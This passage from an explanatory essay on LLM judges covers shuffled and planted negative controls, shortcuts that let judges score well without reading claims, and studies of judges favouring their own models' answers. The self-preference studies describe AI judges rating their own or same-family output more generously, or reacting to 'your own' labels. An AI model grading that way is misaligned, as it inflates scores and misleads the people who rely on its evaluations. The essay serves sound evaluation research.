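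Shuffling within a topic creates more accidental matches, since two airline callers are more likely to want the same thing than two random callers. *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes the same tradeoff in training a judge on mismatched answers. An answer to a very different instruction is too easy to reject, but an answer to a very similar one may be correct. An evaluator can run one shuffle across all transcripts and another within topics, and report the two results separately. If the judge accepts 15% of the mismatches from the first shuffle and 30% from the second, either it relies partly on the topic or the second set contains more accidental matches.

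People have to check a sample of the shuffled pairs to find out which borrowed descriptions actually fit. They should see accepted and rejected pairs in mixed order, without the judge's verdicts, because someone who knows that the judge accepted a pair may look harder for a reason to agree. Suppose the judge accepted 30 of 200 shuffled pairs. People check all 200 and find that 18 descriptions do fit, including 17 that the judge accepted. The judge then wrongly accepted 13 of 182 negatives, or about 7%, rather than 30 of 200, or 15%.

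*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows how misleading constructed labels can be without such a check. The researchers tried to induce a specific false claim in a model's answers, and labelled each answer by whether it had adopted the claim. Judges flagged many answers that had avoided it, which looked like false alarms. Reviewers then examined 25 of these answers. In 22, the judge had found a different, genuine error, which the label missed because it covered only the induced claim. In 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. The reviewers also examined 31 answers that had avoided the claim and that the judge had not flagged, and found no missed errors. By the 3/n rule, the true rates could still be as high as about 12% for genuine false alarms among the apparent ones and 10% for missed errors among the unflagged answers.

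### Testing whether the judge favours its own model's claims

The worry that a judge "favours its own positives" can mean that it accepts anything presented as a positive, or that it accepts claims more readily when the same model proposed them. The shuffled test checks only for the first problem, because a judge that accepts few shuffled pairs might have accepted even fewer if another model had written them.

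Both kinds of favouritism were possible in *REGEN* (Su, Pine and colleagues, 2025). *REGEN* used Gemini Pro as an "auto-rater" to grade texts about product recommendations, which the related model Gemini 1.5 Flash had written from customers' purchase histories and reviews. The judge rated each text seven times, and *REGEN* used the majority score where there was one. Repeated ratings reduce random variation, but they can't reveal either kind of favouritism. Giving the judge a different customer's history would test whether it compares the text with the history. It still wouldn't show whether Gemini Pro would score an unrelated model's texts as generously, because Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote all of them.

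In *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions, and each then graded both sets of answers. The experiment didn't include shuffled answers, so it couldn't separate self-preference from a real difference in quality.

Combining the two ideas gives a two-by-two design, which is an illustrative construction and not a published protocol. Model A is the judge. Models A and B each describe the same 200 transcripts, and the evaluator shuffles both sets in the same way. If transcript 17 gets A's description of transcript 52, it also gets B's description of transcript 52. The judge sees all 800 pairs, one at a time and without the author's name. The results might be:

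| | Model A's descriptions | Model B's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs accepted | 160 of 200 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Shuffled pairs accepted | 30 of 200 (15%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |

The 10-point difference in the first row doesn't prove self-preference, because A may have described the conversations more accurately. Accuracy can't explain the 8-point difference in the second row, because A's description of transcript 52 is wrong about transcript 17, however well it describes 52. A better description of the wrong conversation should even be easier to reject, because it contains more details that don't fit.

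This argument holds only if the two models' mismatches are equally clear. "The speaker wanted help with a problem" fits many conversations, and if A writes more such descriptions than B, the judge will rightly accept more of A's shuffled pairs. People who don't know which model wrote each description should check both sets. If either borrowed description fits a transcript, the evaluator can drop that transcript from both columns of the second row and compare the rest.

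Even when the mismatches are equally clear, A may write in a confident style that any judge would find convincing. To test this, the evaluator can have B judge the same 800 pairs. Suppose B accepts 12% of A's shuffled descriptions and 6% of its own. B is then 6 points more lenient towards A's descriptions, while A is 8 points more lenient towards them. Only the 2-point difference could come from the judges favouring themselves, and the evaluator can't tell from this combined estimate which judge is responsible.

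The estimate is also very imprecise. With 200 transcripts, the 95% interval around A's 8-point difference runs from about 2 to 14 points. The interval around the final 2-point estimate is wider, at plus or minus 8 points, because it combines the errors of four acceptance rates. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 1,500 transcripts.

The 8 points also don't measure how much self-preference adds to A's score on real pairs, because a judge might favour its own model's claims only when they are plausible enough to leave some doubt, and most shuffled claims aren't. A judge that rejected every shuffled pair from both models would show no difference in the second row, but could still be too generous to its own model's plausible mistakes.

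## What passing a shuffled control proves

A judge passes the shuffled test if it accepts most of the real descriptions and few of the borrowed ones. In the running example, the test takes only 200 extra judge calls and no human labels. It also catches the worst kind of judge, one that accepts almost anything. Such a judge can still agree with people often when most items are positives. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that shows such judges exist. An answer made up only of a phrase like "Thought process:", or of symbols without words, could push false positive rates above 80%, even for models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

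The objection is that a random mismatch is much easier to reject than a plausible mistake. Correcting the example's score with the 15% acceptance rate for shuffled pairs, instead of the true false positive rate of 50%, would give (0.80 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or about 81%. That is almost the same as the reported 80%, so the test would seem to confirm a score that is 13 points too high.

Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. A judge that accepts many descriptions of the wrong conversation will almost certainly accept many subtle mistakes too. A judge that rejects all of those descriptions could still accept too many real mistakes, as the matcher that Kumar and colleagues tested may have done.

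### Judges that miss natural mistakes

The best evidence on natural mistakes comes from Jain and colleagues' study of student programs. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged all of it. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's code, the test results, a corrected program and the feedback, and had to analyse each piece of feedback before calling it valid or invalid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, almost 6,000 items in all, and marked 453 of them invalid.

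Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching errors, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid feedback, while most judges rejected less than 25%. But it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge (most accepted over 96%). With so few invalid items, its scores would be about 11 points too low. The newest of these judges are from 2025, so current models may do better.

Of the 453 invalid items, 362 made an incorrect suggestion and 91 referred to code that the student hadn't written. Feedback taken from a different assignment would mostly resemble those 91, because it would mention variables and lines that aren't in the program. Jain and colleagues didn't run a shuffled test, so nobody knows how these judges would have done on one. But a judge could reject nearly all the shuffled feedback and still miss most of the 362 incorrect suggestions.

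Combining the judges helped only a little, because they often missed the same errors. About a quarter of the invalid items fooled all 14 judges, and only 2% fooled none. Jain and colleagues therefore replaced the majority vote with a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This raised the share of invalid feedback rejected from 19.2% to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Across the six labelled models, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. (The panel figures are from after the researchers had repaired badly formatted verdicts.)

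The panel accepts 69% of invalid feedback, and its score is this close only because its errors nearly cancel out. Wrongly accepted items add about 5 points to the score, and wrongly rejected ones remove about 4. These errors balance because the models tested gave little invalid feedback. If only 70% of a new model's feedback were valid, the same panel would report about 88%. The four-vote threshold also came from the human labels, so an evaluator without labels wouldn't know where to set it.

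To get a more accurate estimate, Jain and colleagues applied the formula for the observed pass rate to all 196 combinations of a model and a judge. They used regression to find the 14 shares of valid feedback and 28 judge error rates that best reproduced the observed pass rates while staying close to the values known from human labels. The regression gave ten times as much weight to matching the true negative rates as to matching the true positive rates. Without any labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's feedback, it matched the best panel's maximum error. With labels for five models, the error averaged 1.2 points over six tests; this is not a worst case, because each test had only one model left to test on. The improvement came from human-labelled natural errors, which shuffling can't supply.

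### Controls that are too easy

An evaluator can write negatives by hand instead of shuffling, but these can be too easy as well. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, tested a small first-aid assistant that runs on a phone without a connection. Four judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3) scored 287 answers from 0 to 5, with 45 control answers mixed in:

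- 13 copied the reference answer and had to score 4 or 5.
- 13 only told the user to call emergency services and could score at most 2.
- 13 were fluent but unhelpful and could score at most 3.
- 6 contained one deliberately dangerous instruction. They had to score 0 or 1, and a separate safety check had to flag the danger.

All four judges passed all 45 controls. On the real answers, any two judges gave the same score only 53–64% of the time, although they were within one point of each other 92–98% of the time.

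The controls were much easier to score than the real answers. The judges had the reference answer in the prompt, so a program that gave 5 to exact copies of it and 1 to everything else would have passed all 45 score checks without knowing any first aid. It would have failed only the safety check. Real answers mostly fell between these extremes. For the best version of the assistant, 58% of the scores were 3 or 4 and none was a 5. The controls didn't test whether a judge can tell if such an answer misses one or two important steps or is too general to be useful.

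The planted dangers were also clearer than the real ones. All four judges caught all six planted dangers, but all four flagged only 31 of the 80 real answers that at least one judge flagged as dangerous. Six is also a small sample, so a judge that missed 39% of such dangers would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

The judges may still have been good enough for the purpose. A medical professional scored 40 of the answers without knowing which version had produced them. The judges' averages were at most 0.3 points lower than the professional's, and they ranked the four versions in the same order. This comparison was small, but it is better evidence for the ranking than the 45 controls.

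### Blank and identical answers

In the simplest negative controls, the two answers don't differ, so the correct verdict is always a tie. Usami and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers that were both empty, both made up of spaces, or identical text. The first version of their paper pooled these tests and reported that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly picked a winner 67% of the time. The revised version, which separates them, shows that the model picked a winner in all 40 calls with empty answers and all 40 with spaces, but in none of the 40 with identical text. All of its errors were on blank answers, which matters little if the evaluator removes those before grading.

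A judge that always declared a tie would pass all these tests, so Usami and colleagues also measured how often judges chose the better of two different answers. They took 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. Qwen2.5-32B never picked a winner between identical answers with either of two prompts. It chose the better answer 82% of the time with a neutral prompt, and 59% of the time with a stricter prompt that told it to choose only when one answer had a material advantage. The researchers had set a minimum of 75%. The stricter prompt cut wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204, but raised ties from 1 to 67.

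The reverse also happened. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b picked a winner in 2 of 102 identical pairs, which was too many to show that the true rate was below the 5% limit. It still chose the better of two different answers 89% of the time.

A judge can pass both tests and still grade some kinds of task badly. On another 485 tasks, a version of Qwen3.5 never picked a winner between identical answers, and with the strict prompt it chose the better answer 80% of the time. On tasks about following precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%). If goal, method, tone and outcome differ as much as these tasks do, one control for all four won't show which of them the judge grades badly.

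### Scoring well without reading the claim

A judge can also do well on a test because of how the evaluator built the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this problem in automated interpretability, where language models explain what the internal parts of other models respond to. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features, each active on certain pieces of text. One model writes an explanation of each feature. A judge then reads the explanation and a snippet of text with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the explanation.

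Chen examined 1,001 stored runs of this test for 500 features of GPT-2 small, on the website Neuronpedia. The software had usually cut the positive snippets so that the word with the strongest activation was in the middle, and that word was almost always marked. In the negatives, the middle word was almost never marked. Labeling a snippet positive whenever its middle word was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the LLM judges, which read the explanations. Using only the number of marks gave 0.969, because negatives had more of them. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code, and the 0.979 figure depends partly on a guess about the software version.

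The judges don't seem to have used the middle word as a shortcut. They usually answered correctly when it pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases for each judge. But a judge could score 0.838 on these snippets without understanding any of the explanations, so that score alone is poor evidence that the explanations are good.

A judge can pass a shuffled control and still do worse than a simple rule that ignores the explanation. Chen had another judge, a commercial model called Jev, predict from the explanation where in a snippet the feature would be active. On the stored snippets, its predictions had a correlation of 0.478 with the real activity, and a shuffled explanation removed about 94% of that score, so Jev was clearly using the explanations. But a rule that always predicted activity on the middle word scored 0.72. Jev beat both the shuffled control and the simple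 rule only on new snippets cut at random points, where it scored 0.331 with the right explanation, compared with 0.013 with a shuffled one and 0.015 for the best fixed-position rule.

A judge may also be able to give the right answer without the text it is meant to evaluate. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests that rate an explanation of a text classifier by how well it helps a language model, the simulator, predict the classifier's output. They chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a simulator that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. Simulators given only the task and the class names, without explanations or examples, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. On those datasets, they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts mislead both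 models.

Explanations added little to this for three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed no such gain. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "scholarship" and "professor". Both led to the same average score of 0.712. Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, and Poché and colleagues don't claim that the simulators ignored them. All the simulators were fairly small models without reasoning, so larger ones might behave differently.

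Poché and colleagues showed that replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", which is meant to make the simulator rely on the explanation, creates a new shortcut. They wrote a useless explanation that only named the hidden class, and it scored higher than every real method because it revealed which label meant "surgeon".

### A baseline with the claim removed

The remedy is to measure how well a judge does without seeing the claim and report that result beside its score. In the running example, the evaluator would rerun the test without the descriptions and ask the judge to guess from each transcript whether the missing description was right. People who label real descriptions may find more mistakes in long or confusing transcripts. A judge could then guess many of the verdicts from the transcript alone, and that part of its accuracy would not come from checking descriptions.

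Shuffled pairs largely avoid this problem because the real and shuffled groups contain the same transcripts and descriptions. With planted or human-labelled errors, the groups being compared may differ in content, so the baseline matters most there.

Blanking out the claim may not be enough, because a judge can do badly on a blank just from seeing unusual input. Chen trained a small model on the stored snippets and got a score of 0.526. With blank explanations, the model kept only 12% of that score, which suggests that it depended on them. But the same kind of model trained without any explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of the original score. So an evaluator should also try simple rules based on length, position or formatting, and compare the judge with the best of them.

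Chen also gives the highest balanced accuracy that a rule based on surface features can reach. It is ½ × (1 + d), where d is the largest difference between positives and negatives in how often any surface feature, or combination of features, occurs. Suppose that 60% of the descriptions with planted errors are longer than 30 words, but only 20% of the correct ones are. Rejecting all descriptions over 30 words, without considering what they say, would give a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0.4) = 0.70. If the lengths had the same distribution in both groups, every rule based on length would score exactly 0.5. Chen proposes matching the marks in positive and negative snippets in this way, but has not yet built such a test.

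### A ladder of negatives

An evaluator can use several kinds of negative, ordered from easiest to hardest to reject. The order is a rule of thumb, because a judge that passes a harder test can still fail an easier one. For example, Llama-3.1-8B picked winners between blank answers, yet it always chose the better answer when Usami and colleagues made the difference in quality large enough. The easy tests take little effort, so there is little reason to skip them.

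1. **Empty input.** The evaluator replaces the description with a blank, or gives a pairwise judge two identical answers. A judge that passes doesn't approve things automatically, and the software around it handles blanks correctly. Passing is no evidence that the judge can recognise a wrong description.

2. **Random shuffle.** A judge that passes bases its verdicts at least partly on the transcript, but it may be checking only names or the general topic.

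3. **Same-topic shuffle.** A judge that passes is using details and not just the topic. If a judge fails, accidental matches may be part of the reason.

4. **One planted error.** The evaluator takes a correct description and changes one fact, for example from a new date to a new seat. The correct description should also get a harmless rewording, so that the judge can't spot the error from signs of editing. A judge that passes can detect errors of that kind and size, but the evaluator can't assume that it will detect others. Usami and colleagues planted faults in short programs and confirmed each one by running the code. Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b chose the correct program at least 95% of the time, but chose the better answer on RewardBench 2 only 87–91% of the time. The tasks and instructions also differed, so planting may not explain the whole gap.

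5. **Natural errors labelled by people.** Only these errors measure the false positive rate that affects the score, and an evaluator needs that rate to say how far the score is inflated. It applies to the kinds of mistake in the sample, so a new model that makes different mistakes needs new labels.

Natural errors take a long time to collect when a model makes few of them. Jain and colleagues spent 200 person-hours on five models and found 330 invalid items, or one for every 36 minutes of work. They suggest saving time by labelling the items on which judges disagree most. But such a sample would seldom include the quarter of invalid items that every judge accepted, so an evaluator who wants the false positive rate also needs to label some randomly chosen items.

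## Whether judges favour their own output

A judge's false positive rate may depend on which model wrote the answer. If a judge accepts 50% of other models' wrong answers but 60% of its own, it inflates every model's score, but its own the most. Zheng and colleagues could not tell from their 2023 data whether judges favour their own answers. Later experiments showed that judges often choose their own answers over better ones, and researchers now disagree about why.

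There are four main explanations:

- The judge recognises its own text and favours it for that reason.
- The judge favours text that it finds predictable, and its own text is usually very predictable to it.
- The judge's answer really is better.
- The judge can't tell which answer is better, and its mistakes happen to favour its own. It may be guessing, or it may still hold the mistaken belief that led to its wrong answer.

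A judge that chooses its own answer isn't biased if that answer is better. It would show self-preference if it chose the answer because it recognised its own writing or found the text predictable. These two causes need different remedies, because hiding the author's name doesn't make a text less predictable. A judge that guesses inflates other models' scores as well as its own. Mistaken beliefs can also inflate both, but may still favour the judge's own answers. For example, a judge that wrongly thinks two drugs are safe together will accept that claim from any model, including itself, but may still catch different mistakes by other models.

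### Early evidence for recognition and predictability

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argued that models' ability to recognise their own output helps explain why they favour it. When judging summaries of news articles, models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly.

The correlation between recognising one's own output and preferring it doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A model with a distinctive style might easily recognise its own summaries and also favour that style in any writer's work. Roytburg and colleagues point out that early tests also didn't check whether the judge had written the better answer. Recognition is also hard to measure. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that accuracy depends on how the test presents the text, for example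 one text at a time or in pairs.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed predictability instead, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a text is more surprising to a model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the i-th token the probability pᵢ, perplexity is

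exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity to that model because the model generates text by picking tokens to which it gives high probability.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wataoka and colleagues found significant self-preference in GPT-4, and that judges rated low-perplexity (more predictable) answers more highly than people did. A judge that favours predictable answers doesn't need to know who wrote them, and would favour another model's answer too if it were equally predictable.

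### Subtracting the judge's ordinary mistakes

Neither explanation covers a judge that is simply bad at the task, so Roytburg and colleagues used the control described earlier, which replaces the judge's own answer with another model's inferior one. They repeated four earlier experiments with this control, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. They identified inferior answers using an answer key, a test of the code, or one or more uninvolved language models. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded the average probability that it voted for the inferior answer. They subtracted the probability for other models' answers, the baseline, from the probability for the judge's own answers, and used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

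The results for three judges on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, show how much difference the subtraction makes. (The baseline column is calculated from the other two.)

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answers | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |

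Llama 3.3 70B votes for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, against a baseline of 42.1% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 23.3-point difference can be self-preference. Ordinary mistakes account for the rest, about 64% of the 65.4% figure. Llama 3.1 8B has almost no self-preference, and Llama 3.2 3B votes for its own wrong answers less often than for other models'.

On average, the baseline explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured. About half of the results stayed statistically significant: the abstract gives 51%, and the main table shows 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset. (The abstract can be read as saying that the significant results contain 89.6% of the self-preference. The table supports the reading in the introduction, that 89.6% is the part the baseline explains.)

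The average reduction of 89.6% covers 50 of the 54 combinations. It includes reductions of more than 100%, from judges that judged their own output more harshly than others', and these offset the smaller reductions from judges that still clearly favoured their own. Across the same 50 combinations, the remaining difference averages about 5 points.

The remaining preference was also larger in larger models. On MMLU, it rose steadily within the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 points for the 72-billion-parameter one. Most judges in the study were small, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so the average may understate the problem in the large models that developers now use as judges.

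The four combinations outside the average come from the news summaries. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries a little under half the time, but for other models' inferior summaries about 67–70% of the time. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 underrates its own work, because the other summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than GPT-4's, though still worse than the reference.

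Roytburg and colleagues also checked their choice of replacements in other ways. Leaving out models from the judge's own family barely changed the results. The overall pattern was also similar when they used only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. In that check, Llama 3.3 70B and the two largest Qwen2.5 models still favoured their own versions by 8 to 13 points. Both versions gave the same wrong answer, so a mistaken belief about that answer can't explain the preference. These judges must have been responding to something else in the text, such as its reasoning or wording.

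Asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably help. Of the 15 combinations that Roytburg and colleagues tested with chain-of-thought prompting, seven still showed significant self-preference. On MMLU, the difference for Llama 3.3 70B was 9.7 points with reasoning and 23.3 without. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B went from −2.8 points to 18.4. The two sets of runs covered different numbers of cases, so these comparisons are rough. (The paper's text describes a rise on MMLU, but its tables show lower figures with reasoning for all five judges.)

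For a developer who only wants an accurate score, ordinary mistakes matter as much as self-preference. In the running example, the judge accepts 50% of the wrong descriptions of the speaker's goal. If it would accept 45% of equally wrong descriptions from another model, self-preference accounts for 5 points of the false positive rate. Because a third of the descriptions are wrong, this adds only 1.7 points to the score. Removing self-preference would lower the reported 80% to about 78%, which is still above the true share of 67%.

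### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

Another way to hold quality constant is to give the same answer to different judges. Ansari and colleagues did this with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the answers shuffled and the models' names removed.

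On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed the effect, including those whose answers ranked among the worst. Moving up one place means beating one more of the seven competitors, so 1.22 places amounts to winning an additional 17% or so of the comparisons. The effect was about half as large when the models ranked simulated consultations instead of single answers.

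This result can't be due to better answers alone, because every judge saw the same answers. But it could be due to a judge's mistaken beliefs, or to correct beliefs that the other judges lack. A model that thinks a certain test is essential will recommend it, and then give a high rank to answers that recommend it. Ansari and colleagues compared the judges only with one another, without a correct answer for each question, so they could not say whether a judge or those that disagreed with it had the better view.

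*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference extends to other models in the judge's family. It used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no judge graded its own answers. The obvious measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, is easily distorted by differences in answer quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so every judge tended to prefer Qwen's.

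Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how much support each model family's answers got from their own family's judge and from the other three judges. By this measure, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Taking human verdicts into account did not shrink the effect, but those verdicts were noisy, as the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

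They also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. Answers from the judge's own family had a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for the others. When they added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. This supports Wataoka and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it, because text from a related model is also likely to share the judge's reasoning and style, and predictability may partly reflect those.

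The family bias of 3 to 8 points is similar in size to the average of 5 points that remained after the baseline in the work of Roytburg and colleagues. The measures differ, so the match may be partly coincidence, but both results point to a small average preference that remains after allowing for answer quality.

### Judges that mark themselves down

An average across judges can hide biases in opposite directions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer over an equal one whichever answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when both came from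 other models.

Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly marked theirs down. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of the pairs, 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%. Even among the thirteen judges that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the gap in quality was large, only three had a bias smaller than 8 points in either direction.

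The baseline used by Yang and colleagues probably doesn't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although they say it does. It averages over pairs of other models' answers in which either answer can be the target, so it mainly measures how often the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still seem to favour itself. The scores may also miss real differences between answers. Human experts agreed with the method about whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of a set of deliberately difficult cases. Some of the 30.7 points could therefore come from length, style or quality.

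To reduce the bias, the researchers had four judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three judges improved much less. Chain-of-thought prompting sometimes made the bias slightly worse, which is consistent with the mixed results of Roytburg and colleagues.

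Judges may still favour their own output when they score specific yes/no categories instead of giving an overall preference. Ansari and colleagues report that Pombal, Rei and Martins found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that self-preference persists even when the categories are fully objective. Ansari and colleagues' own judges also favoured their own output, both with and without a set of categories to score.

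### What happens when the judge is told who wrote the answer

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, eliminated writing style by having models select story elements instead of writing. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made elements, such as an event or a character, and repeated the task 30 times. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

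Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the others when the source was hidden. Much of this difference reflected the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than the rest, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, an average self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It disappeared when they dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same two scores. It also lost statistical significance when they kept all ten judges but let the size of the bias vary by judge.

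Judges differed widely in that second analysis, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each judge was neutral. Because the selections contained no text by the models, the experiment provides little evidence on whether judges favour their own writing.

In their next experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores for "own" selections and lowered them for "other" ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the "own" scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered the "other" scores, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both.

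The true source had no effect, but this is not independent evidence against self-preference, because the researchers had paired selections that the same judge had already scored nearly equally. That pairing would have removed most of any preference in advance.

Labels also affected scores for ordinary text. On 90 research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and the novelty score by slightly more. It lowered the feasibility score, so the label does not make a judge more generous on every criterion.

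By contrast, self-preference weakened slightly, by 0.09 places, when Ansari and colleagues attached the models' real names to the answers. This differs from telling a judge "this is yours" because the judge may not connect the name with itself, and other names may also affect its scores. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. A Claude judge would then seem to favour itself and a Gemini judge to mark itself down, even though both were responding to the same reputations.

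### How well three controls work

#### A judge from another family

Using an unrelated judge is the simplest control, and it works against recognition, predictability and shared mistakes at once. Awuni and colleagues' results show why the judge should come from a different model family, not just be a different model. When an evaluation compares many families, no single judge is unrelated to all of them. The evaluator can instead use a panel and, for each comparison, count only the judges related to neither model. In Awuni and colleagues' data, replacing a balanced panel with panels that had a different mix of families changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

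Replacing the judge with an unrelated model removes self-preference but can still make the scores less accurate. In the running example, suppose the new judge still accepts 95% of right descriptions but accepts 60% of wrong ones instead of 50%. The reported score rises from 80% to about 83%, further from the truth.

#### Hidden authorship

Removing labels such as "your previous answer" is easy and prevents the effect that Chae and colleagues found. It matters most in systems where a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the prompt often labels the draft as the model's own. But the judges in Ansari and colleagues' experiment still favoured their own answers when names were hidden.

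Rewording every answer with a third model could make the judge's own text harder to recognise and less predictable. It can also introduce errors or hide differences in clarity that the judge is supposed to grade. Even an accurate rewording keeps the content the same, so it can't help when the judge and the answer share a mistake. Evaluators should check that there is a preference to remove before they reword answers. Roytburg and colleagues found no self-preference in two of three judges, after subtracting the baseline, on the reading-comprehension questions that Mahbub and Feng had used to test disguised authorship.

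#### Human or verifiable labels

Labels from people, answer keys or code tests show when the judge's answer really is better, but they don't by themselves distinguish self-preference from poor judging. This is why Roytburg and colleagues also needed the replacement answers. An evaluator with labels for wrong answers from several models can calculate the judge's false positive rate for each model. A higher rate for the judge's own model suggests self-preference if the mistakes are equally hard to spot.

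Labels are the best of the three controls for measuring how far off a score is, because they count every wrong acceptance, whatever its cause. They are also the most expensive, and they are only as accurate as their source. For the open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used other language models to decide which answer was better, and those models could have their own biases.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

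No study described here tests all four explanations on the same items. As an illustration, an experiment could do so by combining the studies' methods, though nobody has published this design as a protocol. It would use questions with verifiable answers and hide the authors' names. The judge would compare a correct reference answer with a wrong answer from either its own model or another model that had made the same mistake. The researchers would choose or reword the wrong answers so that each model had some that were predictable to the judge and some that were not.

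| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The judge's answer is better | The judge rarely votes for its own answers when they are wrong |
| The judge can't tell | It votes for both models' wrong answers equally often |
| The judge prefers predictable text | It votes more often for predictable wrong answers, whoever wrote them |
| The judge recognises its own text | It votes more often for its own wrong answers, even when the other model's are equally predictable |

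More than one explanation could be true, so the size of each difference would matter as much as whether it exists. For example, if self-preference fell from 10 points to 4 when the answers were equally predictable, predictability would probably be the cause of about 6 of those points.

The last row needs a further test, because a judge could favour its own text for some feature other than authorship. The researchers could ask the judge, in a separate request, which answers it had written. If recognition is the cause, the preference should be strongest for answers the judge identifies as its own, and should extend to other models' answers that it mistakes for its own. Stronger evidence would come from training the judge to recognise its text better and checking whether the preference grows, since this changes the supposed cause directly.

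The two-by-two shuffled test described earlier can't replace this experiment, because most of its mismatches are too obvious.

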